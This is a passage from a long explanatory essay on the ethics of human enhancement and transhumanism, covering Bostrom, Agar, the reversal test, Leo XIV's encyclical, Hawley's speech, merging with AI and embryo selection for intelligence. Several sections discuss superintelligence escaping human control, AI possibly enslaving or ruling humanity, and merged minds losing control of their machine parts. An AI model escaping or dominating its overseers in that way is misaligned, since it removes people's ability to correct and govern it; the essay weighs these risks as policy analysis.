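Bostrom replies to both men that "dignity" can mean either a moral status, which gives someone a right to basic respect, or a kind of excellence, which people have to very different degrees. He thinks posthumans could have both. On excellence, he points out that the characters in *Brave New World* are not posthuman. Their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them, which is the opposite of what transhumanists propose. On status, he argues that respecting new groups does not require respecting others less. Western societies have extended full moral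 status to men without property, women and non-white people, and they could extend it to posthumans, "flesh or silicon".

This history is less reassuring than Bostrom suggests. Opponents of votes for women often claimed, wrongly, that women were less capable than men, whereas posthumans who believed themselves far more capable than ordinary people would be right. Bostrom also writes as though we would decide whether to accept posthumans as equals, when they might be the ones deciding whether to accept us.

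A better reply to Fukuyama comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls compared moral equality to being inside a circle, where a point near the edge is as much inside as the centre. On this view, people are equals because each has enough of the relevant capacities, even if others have much more. Equality does not require a Factor X, and a posthuman genius would have no greater moral claim than anyone else.

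Fukuyama could answer that posthumans might deny ordinary people equal moral status. This would be logically consistent, just as it is when humans deny that status to chimpanzees. Whether posthumans did so would depend on their values and institutions. Fukuyama's argument then becomes a political forecast, which is plausible enough to worry about but doesn't support the claim that posthumans would lack dignity.

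A critic in The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* also defends that claim. The critic discusses a different essay, in which Bostrom borrows an account of dignity from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, and complains that Bostrom ignores Kolnai's warnings against the kind of posthuman world Bostrom imagines. Kolnai tried to describe dignity as people experience it, and they have experienced it only in human beings. It is therefore hard to know what would count as dignified in someone who could adjust her own grief with a dial. This is a reason to doubt that posthumans would have dignity, but equally a reason to doubt confident claims that they would have none.

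### Leo XIV on artificial intelligence

These four writers mainly discussed human biology. The Pope has since applied similar ideas to AI in his first encyclical, a formal letter of Church teaching. He signed it on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican released it ten days later, according to National Catholic Register's *Full Text of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (2026).

Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, treats transhumanism and posthumanism as "underlying narratives" in a chapter on technology and domination. He then discusses human limits and the human heart together with the grandeur of the person. Leo believes there is an authentic way to become "more than human" through grace, the help that Christians believe God gives. He shares the transhumanist hope that people can go beyond what they are now, but he rejects the idea that technology can take them there. Kass had made a similar argument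 about longevity. He thought people really long for wholeness, wisdom or God, which no number of extra years would supply.

Leo calls AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* emphasises that neither he nor the Church opposes technological progress, and lists easier access to complex information among AI's benefits. Most of the encyclical, however, is about AI's dangers and what to do about them.

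Leo also wants AI to be "disarmed". He explains that this means preventing it from dominating humanity, freeing it from the control of monopolies and opening it to public debate, not rejecting the technology. These demands concern power, and in principle a developer could meet them while building more capable systems. They would rule out superintelligence only if Yampolskiy or Aguirre is right that such a machine would escape human control.

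### Hawley and the common man

Senator Josh Hawley attacked transhumanism more fiercely at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington on 4 September 2025. He began with the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, whose hero finds a plant that restores youth and then loses it to a serpent. Much like Kass, he concluded from the story that human dignity is bound up with frailty and death. He also objected on grounds of class, calling transhumanism "an elite project by definition" because it aims to overcome common limits and common lives, which means replacing common people. He argued that farmers, assembly-line workers and builders live by their bodies and so would have no place in a utopia made of silicon.

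Hawley's argument confuses two meanings of "common". Death is common in that everyone faces it, including billionaires, and a cure that reached everybody would not replace farmers. Hawley also misreads Julian Huxley, who wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley concludes that Huxley wanted only an elite to transcend humanity, but Huxley hoped the whole species would. Hawley is more convincing when he calls Huxley a eugenicist and when he asks who would own the new technology. He fears that genetically modified people will use AI to rule everyone else, and that self-driving vehicles will put 3.5 million truckers out of work.

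"Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", Senator Hawley declared. He proposed that only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatment. He also called for property rights in personal data, and for companies to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine. He wanted the government to inspect the most advanced systems, strict standards to protect children from harmful chatbots, and freedom for the states to pass their own AI laws. His proposals did not include a ban on superintelligence. The headline of his office's *ICYMI* (2025) mentioned the threat to "the working man" but not transhumanism.

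Hawley went further than the October statement in one respect, since a law against self-driving trucks would forbid a technology that already exists. But a company could obey all of his rules and still build a superintelligence, as long as it let the inspectors in. That is an odd gap for someone who considers the transhumanist project so dangerous to the republic, but it makes more sense if he cares mainly about people's work and their power over their own lives, which ordinary laws can help protect.

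A fellow conservative thought Hawley was wrong to target transhumanism. *The Severe Downsides of ‘Transhumanism’ Paranoia*, published in The American Conservative, calls transhumanism a fringe notion. The critic suspects that Hawley needs a frightening opponent to sell his economic populism, and considers rich men who pursue eternal youth bizarre but mostly harmless. The critic accepts protections for data and children, and even some basic rules against a machine takeover, but considers limits on automation "idiotic". The critic argues that robots could pick fruit and help build houses, which would reduce the demand for immigrant workers, and that China would pull ahead if America restrained its AI industry.

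The critic may well be right that few Americans are transhumanists, but a rare belief can still matter if the people who hold it run AI companies. Torres has collected mixed evidence on whether they do. The warning about China is harder to dismiss, and it counts against any restriction that one country adopts alone, including a ban on superintelligence.

### Which arguments need religious premises

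Hawley ended his speech by arguing that because there is only one God, Americans allow no man or class of men to rule over them. An atheist could reach the same conclusion from equal rights, and Hawley's proposals on jobs, data and children don't depend on theology. Habermas's and Fukuyama's arguments don't depend on God either. Bostrom suspects that Kass's unease comes from religious feeling, but Kass says he is defending mortality by natural reason, apart from any question about an afterlife. The four benefits of dying that Kass describes don't depend on faith. His claim that the soul longs for something beyond earthly life is closer to religion, although he gives Plato's versions as well as the Bible's.

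Sandel's view is the hardest to classify as religious or secular, because he calls the sense of life as a gift partly religious but says that it also makes sense to people without religion. Kahane (2011), in *Mastery Without Mystery*, argues that Sandel's humility makes sense only for someone who believes in a cosmic order with a place for humans in it. If God exists, Kahane argues, nothing is truly unbidden, because an agent is ultimately responsible for everything that happens. The Moravian Church, a Protestant movement, once drew lots to decide whether couples should marry, but its members thought that the lots expressed God's will rather than chance. If God does not exist, a child's genes come from blind chance, and it is hard to see why anyone should be humble before that when they could do better. Kahane adds that people who forbid a technology in order to preserve chance are themselves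 trying to master it.

Kahane's argument is convincing against reverence for whatever happens to be given. It is weaker against Sandel's view of families, because an atheist can believe that children do better when their parents accept them as they are. To use that view against enhancement, Sandel would need evidence that parents who selected a child's genes would be less accepting, and there is little so far.

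Non-believers can share part of Leo's argument. National Catholic Register's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’* notes that he first describes humanity's task of shaping its own era in terms of dignity, justice and fraternity, and makes the specifically Christian case later. But his view that people become "more than human" through grace depends on belief in God. Even that belief doesn't settle whether to oppose transhumanism, since some Christians are transhumanists. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a Christian transhumanist response to the encyclical, agrees with Leo that AI must not become the next bomb and hopes that it will be a step towards human flourishing. A believer who thinks that God made people in his own image could conclude that they should not alter that image, or that he meant them to be creators too.

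## Arguments against radical enhancement and the charge of status quo bias

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar objects only to radical enhancement, so his argument does not depend on a view about God or about talents as gifts. He has defended parents' freedom to choose their children's genes, and he would let people use genetic technology to run as fast as today's Olympic sprinters, but he objects to going much further. *Humanity's End* (2010) argues against four advocates of radical enhancement: Kurzweil, Bostrom, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey and the sociologist James Hughes. Agar developed the argument in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014).

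Moderate and radical enhancement differ only in degree. Agar calls an enhancement moderate if it leaves people within or close to the present human range. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) gives Agar's benchmarks: Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122. A drug that let someone run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds would be a borderline case, since Bolt's record is 9.58, while implants that let a runner keep up with a cheetah would clearly be radical.

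### What the enhanced would lose

Agar starts from species-relativism, the thesis that members of one species can rightly prize experiences and values that members of another have no reason to prize. He illustrates it with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with emotionless copies called pod people. As Davies (2017) explains in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Agar sees nothing objectively bad about being a pod person, since pod people are content and glad to be rid of their emotions. He still thinks it would be a mistake for a human to become one, even if she knew she would be glad afterwards. Agar (2014) makes a similar argument about chimpanzees in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*. He does not consider them objectively inferior, but he thinks his values make it wrong for him to become a chimpanzee or a posthuman.

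People should therefore judge an enhancement by what they value now, not by whether their enhanced selves would approve. The philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), uses chess to explain what Agar thinks they would lose. Prize money is an external good, which success at chess happens to produce. Planning an attack and thinking through an endgame are internal goods, because they are part of playing. A mind that saw the best move instantly would win more money, but it would no longer plan attacks or think through endgames.

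Agar adds that people care about feats they can accurately imagine performing. A weekend runner gets something out of watching Bolt because she can imagine herself running faster, but she could not imagine herself doing a posthuman mathematician's work. IEET's *Should we bet on radical enhancement?* points out that this argument doesn't cover external goods. If the mathematician's work led to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, patients would want the cure even if no one could follow the proof.

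Losing other people would matter more than losing chess. Agar thinks a woman with radical cognitive enhancement might come to relate to her unenhanced husband as adults relate to children. If both were enhanced, their new interests might diverge. Davies thinks this is too pessimistic. A woman who had outgrown Bach would probably still love music, and couples with unequal minds could still enjoy food, sex and travel together. But he accepts that the risk is real, because the gap would be much wider than any that marriages have had to survive.

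Agar also worries that radical enhancement would have no natural stopping point. Children outgrow their toys, but they eventually become adults with fairly settled interests. Someone who kept raising her intelligence would keep outgrowing whatever she cared about. Davies compares her situation to that of friends walking along an endless beach that gets slightly nicer the further they go. A few people might walk for ever, but most would sit down somewhere, even though the spot was arbitrary.

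Davies and Blackford both think that species-relativism adds little to Agar's argument. A young radical who dreads becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father has a reason to resist the change, even though ruthless capitalists are human. Blackford adds that human values vary widely and may include impatience with human limits. If they are right, Agar's argument depends on what each person cares about. It gives a happily married man a strong reason to refuse radical cognitive enhancement, but a much weaker one to someone who has few attachments and dislikes who she is.

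Bostrom had already argued that some ordinary human values require posthuman capacities. In a letter published in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (2007), he took up Agar's example of a universal value, the elimination of horrible diseases. If lethal diseases disappeared and people kept dying of other causes at the present rate, life expectancy would be about 1,000 years. So anyone who wants never to get cancer, heart disease or dementia already wants something posthuman. Agar has since conceded that his argument about identity and lost values, which is directed against becoming vastly more intelligent, offers no grounds for rejecting radical life extension.

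### The danger to those who stay human

Agar's other main argument, which the philosopher Cian Brennan summarises in *Weak transhumanism* (2023), concerns people who never enhance themselves. A rock has no moral status, a sheep has some and a person has more, so there might be a still higher status, which would belong to "post-persons". Humans test drugs on animals for human benefit, and post-persons might likewise experiment on humans to benefit themselves. They might even be justified in doing so. Anyone who accepts Rawls's view of equality will deny this, but that would be little comfort to the people experimented on.

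Agar's evidence is how humans treat other animals. This is only one case, and some humans campaign for better treatment of chimpanzees. But no other case of such a large gap in intelligence is known, and most of the animals have fared badly. Agar also expects a milder loss, in which ordinary scientists would know that posthumans had discovered where the universe came from but would be unable to understand the answer.

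### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. They cite a study of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. When researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price, 60% of customers with the more reliable supply and 58% of those with the less reliable one chose to keep what they had. Under 6% of each group chose the other group's combination.

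Their test for this bias has four steps:

1. Someone believes that raising a trait, such as intelligence, would make things worse overall.
2. Ask her whether lowering it would make things better.
3. If she thinks that lowering it would also make things worse, ask her why the present level should be the best one.
4. If she has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning is that a trait can take many values, and few of them are better than everything nearby, so it would be a coincidence if humans already had one of those. The test shows only that the objector owes an explanation, and sometimes she has one. For example, if everybody grew four inches taller, doorways and clothes would no longer fit and nobody would gain much, so it makes sense to leave height alone. Sandel may pass the test too, since he seems to think that parents should have less influence over their children's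 traits than they do now.

Hardly anyone wants to make people less intelligent, so those who oppose making them more intelligent have something to explain. Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations and reject them all:

| Why the present level of intelligence might be best | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Evolution would already have found the best level. | Bigger brains once used up scarce food and made birth more dangerous, but food is now plentiful and surgeons can perform caesareans. Evolution also favours having descendants, which is not the same as living well. |
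| The change would cost more than it was worth. | Schools might have to rewrite their curricula, but they would do this once and the benefits would be permanent. |
| The change might go badly wrong. | It might also go better than anyone expects, and more intelligent people could do more about pandemics and other dangers. |
| People have reason to benefit those who will exist anyway, but not to create different, better-off people. | Those alive now would gain from new cures. They would think it foolish to lower their own intelligence by eating lead paint, so they should be glad to raise it. |

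The double reversal test is meant to deal with all four explanations at once. Suppose a chemical gets into the water supply that will cause everyone mild brain damage, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the effect, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Many years later the chemical begins to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were before the accident. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to poison the water to stop this. But people who agree are willing to accept higher intelligence, with its costs and risks, when it arrives by itself. It is hard to see why the same result would be bad if they had chosen it in the first place.

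Both tests also apply to lifespan. In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the President's Council on Bioethics, under Kass, expressed many doubts about much longer lives. It asked whether these doubts meant that people should want to reverse some of the last century's gains, and said that it would not favour this. It also denied that the present average was ideal, but did not pursue the point. Bostrom and Ord reply that the council should have explained why both longer and shorter lives would be worse. In the double test, pollution threatens to shorten everyone's healthy life, and doctors slow ageing to compensate. When the air clears, people can expect to live longer than before, and nobody would propose that they take up heavy smoking to return to the earlier lifespan.

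### Which of Agar's premises survive

The simple test hardly applies to Agar, because he does not think that the present level of intelligence is best. He would be happy to see it rise somewhat and objects only to a very large rise. A very large fall would presumably be bad too, and there is nothing suspicious about believing both. Suppose that the present level of a trait is 100, that the best level is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 250, and that things get steadily worse with distance from the best level in either direction. A change of 5 points would be bad both ways only if the best level were between 97.5 and 102.5, which has a 2.5% chance. A change of 50 points would be bad both ways if the best level were between 75 and 125, which has a 25% chance. For a change of 100 points, the chance is 50%. Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that their test is less conclusive for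 very large changes.

The double test has a similar limit, because the brain damage in the story is mild. If the poison were strong enough, its disappearance would turn everyone into a posthuman within a few years. Keeping a little of it in the water might then seem reasonable, at least to someone who shared Agar's worries.

Bostrom and Ord could reply by repeating the mild version. They imagine a series of poisonings, with a therapy after each one, until average intelligence is far above today's. They ask at which point people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison. The question has no obvious answer, and it is awkward for Agar because he accepts moderate enhancement. Cian Brennan turns this into a policy he calls weak transhumanism. Each generation would adopt a moderate enhancement, see how it turned out and then decide whether to go on. Eventually people would be posthuman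 by our standards, although nobody would have gone through a radical change.

Agar answers that a gradual change can be as bad as a sudden one. People try to prevent dementia even though it usually develops slowly. The comparison is not quite fair, because a person with advanced dementia can't explain what she has gained, while a posthuman presumably could. Davies gives a better example, in which a young couple in love go into politics and, over many years, their marriage becomes a convenience they keep up for the voters. They have no regrets, and look back on their early love as naive. If they had foreseen this at the start, they would still have had good reason to avoid it.

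This defends attachment to existing goods as a reason for adults to refuse radical cognitive enhancement. It works less well against Brennan's policy, under which no individual would lose attachments she had already formed. Later generations might care about us no more than we care about *Homo erectus*, a loss that Brennan accepts as part of progress. Agar agrees that children born into a posthuman society would not be inferior, and says only that parents may reasonably prefer to have human children. That preference is a good reason for a couple not to have posthuman children, but to justify stopping their neighbours from having them, Agar has to rely on the danger to everyone else.

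That danger is the premise that best survives the charge of status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord discuss enhancements that only some people receive, and ask whether it would be good if the rich suffered slight brain damage instead. Few people would say yes. But someone who fears a wide gap between groups can pass the reversal test by applying it to the gap. She thinks a wider gap would be worse than today's and a narrower one better, so she isn't claiming that the status quo is ideal. Agar also argues that enhancers must show that the outcomes they hope for are very probable, not just possible. This seems fair for a change that nobody could reverse, but it would be too strict for small steps that people could abandon if they went wrong.

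Blackford sees another risk in people's lack of experience with radical enhancement. People often make choices that will change their values, such as having children or training as doctors, but they can watch parents and doctors first, whereas nobody has ever met a posthuman. This is a reason to go slowly, though it would weaken as more people enhanced themselves and others saw how they fared.

Transition costs are a weak objection to greater intelligence but a stronger one to longer lifespans, because some of those costs would be permanent. A society without ageing would have to rethink pensions only once, but it would always have fewer young people.

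Agar also argues against ending ageing on the grounds that ageless people would be terrified of dying because they would have much more to lose. If driving to the cinema and back carries a one in ten million risk of death, someone with 40 years left would lose an average of about two minutes of life by going, and someone with 1,000 years left would lose about 53 minutes. Agar concludes that the person with 1,000 years left would stay at home. But a good evening out might be worth 53 minutes, and she would have good reason to pay for a safer car. Davies adds that people rarely calculate risks like this, and that after a few weeks alone almost any outing looks attractive. The fear of death is therefore a poor reason to reject longer lives, even if it made some people more cautious.

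### Hughes turns the argument against machines

Hughes, one of the four transhumanists whom Agar criticised in *Humanity's End*, partly accepted Agar's argument sixteen years later. In his essay *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) still thinks that Agar was wrong about enhanced humans, but he now considers the argument a strong one against creating "completely alien machine minds". He reasons that if beings far beyond human comprehension ran the world, people would be living under their rule even if those beings meant well, and that nobody is obliged to create them.

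Hughes expects human enhancement to be gradual, as it has been from fire and spectacles to cochlear implants and weight-loss drugs, whereas superintelligent machines, he writes, are "arriving all at once". A woman who gets a brain implant for dementia, and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing, is still part of a family and still votes. Enhanced people would appear one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate.

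The first half of this contrast holds only for some enhancements. Spectacles and cochlear implants restore capacities, and nothing on Hughes's list takes people far beyond the human range. The list therefore shows only that moderate enhancement, which Agar accepts, has been gradual. Uploading a mind would be an abrupt change. There is also no guarantee that enhancement would be democratic. Hughes says in the same essay that billionaires already behave like hostile posthumans, buying political power and control of information. Billionaires would probably be among the first to buy radical enhancements.

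Hughes gives no evidence that superintelligence will arrive all at once, and AI has not developed that way so far. The public has used successive chatbots since 2022, and the OpenAI scores that Kaplan cites rose fast, but in steps. A sudden jump could still come if Good was right about an intelligence explosion. Brennan gives Hughes some support here. Following Hutter, he thinks biology would probably prevent such an explosion in enhanced humans unless they uploaded themselves.

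Hughes could make his case without claiming that AI will arrive suddenly. A company can offer a new model to millions of people on the day it is finished, whereas a child with edited genes takes twenty years to grow up. Governments would therefore have far less time to notice a mistake with machines, even if each model were only slightly better than the last. Enhanced people would also start out with human families and feelings. A machine need not have anything like them, and he points out that the range of possible machine minds is much larger than the range that has evolved among mammals.

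Hughes goes too far, however, in saying that AI laboratories are pursuing what Agar feared "almost point for point". Much of Agar's argument is about what someone would lose by becoming posthuman, but the people who build a superintelligence do not become one. The only parts that apply to machines are his argument about the danger to everyone else and his fear that ordinary people's efforts would come to seem pointless.

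Hughes has not become an unconditional opponent of superintelligence either. He proposes what he calls a conservative immigration policy for machine minds. Democratic states would decide whether to allow AI with a will of its own, examine its values and behaviour, and extend its legal rights as it earned their trust. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, by contrast, would never allow an AI to become a legal person.

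## Whether merging with machines or raising human intelligence is an alternative

Hughes treats enhanced people and superintelligent machines as rival futures, but some transhumanists want to use enhancement to cope with the machines. Altman and Musk have suggested that people merge with AI to keep up with it. Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop building it, and want to raise human intelligence so that researchers might work out how to align a superintelligence. Raising intelligence takes so long that it would be useless without that halt, whereas merging seems urgent only if nobody can stop AI development.

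### The case for merging

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman writes that he believes people will build superhuman AI unless they destroy themselves first. He expects conflict if humans and AI both want to be the dominant species, because only one can be. He therefore thinks people should join with the machines in a single team whose members care about one another. He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and guesses that without one, humanity will create digital intelligence and then fade away.

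Altman uses the word "merge" very loosely. He thinks merging began with phones and social media feeds, which already direct what people do and how they feel, and that it might later involve electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. In a 2016 interview, quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, he said that the "full-on-crazy version" was uploading our brains to the cloud, and that he would love it. He still held to the idea in 2025, when he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026) reports that OpenAI became the lead investor in Merge Labs, his own brain-interface company, in January 2026.

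Musk gave similar reasons for Neuralink, the implant company he co-founded in 2016. He has said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast connection to the brain would give them the option of keeping up. He thinks the main obstacle is bandwidth, because people can take in a picture at a glance but have to answer by typing on a phone with two thumbs.

Altman's belief that nobody can stop superhuman AI is hard to reconcile with his call for worldwide coordination at the end of the essay, and with the limits he and Brockman proposed in November 2026, which assume that laboratories can restrain themselves. If they can, people have another way to avoid being left behind. The prediction of conflict is doubtful too, since a machine might not want to dominate anything. Merging would be unnecessary for safety if developers could build an AI that cares about people, and it seems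 a poor precaution if they can't.

*Humanity's Next Leap*, a newsletter essay, makes a better case for merging, which doesn't depend on a war between species. It argues that it is hard to imagine how people will keep their grasp on the world without faster fusion with machines. Someone with a much better memory and quicker access to a machine's reasoning might be able to supervise the machine for longer. That would also fit OpenAI's proposal, under which the limits on AI could rise as human capabilities grow. But the case depends on what a brain interface can do for a healthy person.

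### What brain implants can do

So far, implants mostly restore lost abilities. Cochlear implants let deaf people hear, and electrodes deep in the brain ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Neuralink had enrolled 21 people in its trials by January 2026. Its device has about 1,000 electrodes, and paralysed volunteers have used it to move a cursor and play computer games by thinking.

University laboratories have produced some of the best results for speech. In 2024 researchers in California reported that a man with motor neurone disease could use a brain implant to produce sentences by trying to speak, at about 32 words a minute and with 97% of the words correct. Two other teams had reached 62 and 78 words a minute in 2023, but with many more mistakes. People speak at about 160 words a minute in ordinary conversation. No implant has yet made a healthy person more intelligent. The closest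 result is a 2018 experiment in which researchers used electrodes to improve the memory of a few epilepsy patients by about a third.

Better devices may not change this soon. According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom thought brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence, partly because of the health risks. He also pointed out that healthy people can get most of the benefit of a computer by looking at it, since their eyes take in about ten million bits a second.

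Musk's point about bandwidth concerns the brain's output. Two Caltech neuroscientists, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, replied to it in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They estimated that people think and act at about ten bits a second, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube. On their account, an implant would transmit a healthy person's thoughts about as fast as a telephone does, because the thumbs aren't what limits people. It would still be wonderful for someone who can't speak.

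Uploading would avoid the bottleneck, but it is much further off. In 2024 scientists finished mapping the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. Torres (2026) reports in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* that the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all expect superintelligence within five years. If they are right, hardly anyone will have merged with machines by then, unless heavy chatbot use counts as merging.

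### Replacement in small steps

Torres argues that even if the technology worked, merging would still replace humanity, only more slowly. An AI can't become a biological human, so the two could merge only if humans became digital. If everyone did so, no members of our species would remain, which is extinction by Torres's definition. Torres accepts pacemakers and cochlear implants, which improve human life as it is, but objects to technologies that would turn people into something else.

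Torres makes Altman sound worse than he is, though. Torres claims that, by Altman's own account, those who don't merge will be enslaved and then eliminated. Altman said that without a merge "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us", which is a prediction about humanity as a whole, not a plan for people who refuse. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. That statement is consistent with wanting only better tools, though he may not mean it.

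The argument from small steps also needs a reason why people would keep going, since someone who gets a hearing implant has not committed to uploading their brain. Torres thinks people will continue out of habit, as they get used to AI writing students' essays and keeping lonely people company. Competition seems a stronger force. If one lawyer's implant let her check a contract in a minute, her rivals would need one too to keep their clients. No law requires anyone to own a smartphone, yet it is increasingly hard to park a car or open a bank account without one. Torres quotes Kurzweil as saying that anyone who chooses not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate".

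Torres also predicts that billionaires will never let ordinary people join them in the cloud. This is consistent with the complaint that everyone will have to merge, because a job can require something that the applicant can't afford. But Torres is too confident in this prediction. Technology companies usually want as many customers as they can get, and by Torres's own figures ChatGPT has 900 million users a week.

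For now, competition pushes people towards delegating work to machines more than towards getting implants. A lawyer can already have a chatbot read a contract, without surgery. This weakens the case for merging with machines as a way to keep up with them, because if the machine does the reading, it matters little whether it is in her head or on her desk.

The difficulty would grow as the machines improved. Suppose a woman's brain and her machine part start out doing equal amounts of thinking, and the machine part then doubles in power every year while her brain stays the same. After one year her brain does a third of the thinking, and after seven years it does less than 1%. Torres quotes Musk as predicting a similar shift across the world, with biological intelligence soon making up less than 1% of the total.

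Musk answers that human brains already work this way. The cortex does most of a person's thinking, but much of that thinking serves wants that come from older parts of the brain, such as hunger and fear. A small part can therefore direct a much more intelligent one. But the cortex can't work without the rest of the brain, whereas the machine part could run without the woman, and the company that made it could change it overnight. Aguirre's question about a fern and General Motors would then apply to her too, because her wants might no longer steer the machine. Merging would not solve the problem of control, because each merged person would have a small version of it in her own head.

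### More intelligent people first

Yudkowsky and Soares distrust plans that depend on getting along with a superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they suggest using a halt in AI development to make some people much more intelligent. They think alignment is too hard for today's researchers, and that humanity can't learn from its mistakes because the first serious one would kill everyone. More intelligent researchers might be better at telling a plan that will work from one they only hope will work. They would also start out with human feelings, so other people would have more reason to trust them than to trust an AI that offered to solve the problem.

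The idea is older than the book. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) discussed a study of embryo selection that Bostrom wrote with Carl Shulman, a former MIRI research fellow. Doctors usually create several embryos during IVF (in vitro fertilisation). If a genetic test could predict which would grow into the most intelligent adult, the parents could choose that one.

The average gain depends on how much the embryos' predicted IQs differ and on how far the best of them stands out:

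gain = (spread of predicted IQ among the embryos) × (how many spreads the best one lies above the average)

Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). The best of 10 embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 7.5 × 1.54, or about 11.5 points. The best of 100 is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 18.8 points. Ten times as many embryos therefore increase the gain by only about 60%.

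The figure of 7.5 assumes that scientists know the effect of every common genetic variant that matters for intelligence, which they don't. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) used the genetic scores available at the time and found an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos, a typical number for one round of IVF. An individual child may do better or worse than that average because of upbringing and genes the score misses, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*. The researchers also checked their method for height, which is easier to predict than IQ, in 28 large families with grown children. The child with the best score was the tallest in only seven families, and in five the child predicted to be tallest was shorter than the family's average, Science News reported in *Why screening DNA for 'designer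 babies' probably won't work*.

Genetic scores have improved since, but they distinguish siblings less well than strangers, partly because scores also pick up family background among strangers. Embryos from one couple are siblings. A UC Davis magazine quotes the historian Emily Merchant as saying that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the differences among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that such a score could ever explain at most 14% of IQ differences within families, which would mean a gain of about 6 points from choosing among ten embryos.

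A newer commercial score may already have reached that level. It explains about 16% of the differences in results on a short reasoning test and keeps most of its predictive power when researchers compare siblings, but the company keeps the formula secret. Its developers argue that short tests are noisy, which makes the score look less predictive than it is. With a correction for that noise, the gain from choosing among ten embryos would be a little over 7 points.

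The table applies the same formula to each assumption:

| Genetic score | Spread among embryos | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores available in 2019 | 2.2 points | 2.5 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Sceptic's ceiling | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| Newer commercial score, after correction | 4.8 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Real patients would gain less, because some embryos don't survive freezing and others fail to implant, and the best one may be among them. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* accounted for these losses in two groups of IVF patients and found that a 2016 score expected to add about 3 points when choosing among ten embryos would add less than one.

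Even an 11.5-point IQ gain from embryo selection would not produce a new kind of researcher. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145, or roughly 460,000 Americans, and very few of them work on alignment. Hiring some of them would be much quicker than raising cleverer children. Embryo selection would help with alignment only if it could produce people much more intelligent than anyone alive today.

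Shulman and Bostrom described a possible way to raise human intelligence, called iterated embryo selection. Scientists would choose the embryos with the highest predicted intelligence, turn cells from them into sperm and eggs within about six months, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. Ten rounds of choosing the best embryo in ten might add at most 130 IQ points, although nobody knows what an IQ of 230 would mean, since no test goes that high. Gwern thinks the method could eventually produce enormous gains but still needs many laboratory breakthroughs.

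### How long it would take

If parents choose an embryo early in 2027, the child could be born that year and start work as a researcher in 2052, at 25. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2031, as the company heads' forecasts allow, governments would have to hold it back for 21 years. With iterated selection, if scientists needed ten years to master the technique and five more for ten rounds, the first children would be born around 2042 and start work in 2067, after a halt of 36 years. The researchers might then need decades more to solve the problem.

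Some supporters hope to save twenty years by editing genes in the brains of adults, but nobody has yet made anyone more intelligent that way. Raising human intelligence therefore can't replace a ban on superintelligence, because it needs a long ban first. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and MIRI's proposed treaty allows for a halt of decades, so the timing is less of a problem for them than for anyone who hopes that enhancement will make a ban unnecessary.

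It is less clear that more intelligent people would make the world safer. In 2013 MIRI was unsure whether iterated selection would help. A more intelligent humanity might be wiser about AI, but it might also build AGI sooner, because work on AGI is easier to divide among many people than work on making it friendly. A ban would reduce that danger, but some gifted people would probably find ways round it. Intelligence also doesn't guarantee good judgement. John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the last century, reportedly thought around 1950 that the United States should launch a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

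Opponents of transhumanism have other objections besides the claim that enhancement is wrong in itself. Habermas's complaint about designed children would clearly apply to a child whom scientists had bred to solve alignment, since she might prefer a different career. Competition could also make embryo selection hard to refuse. Martschenko and Trejo (2026), in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, write that at least two American companies already offer embryo tests for intelligence, and they fear a "genetic arms race". Britain, France and Germany have banned such selection, though with loopholes. A country might lift its ban if its neighbours' selected children were winning the best jobs and making the discoveries.

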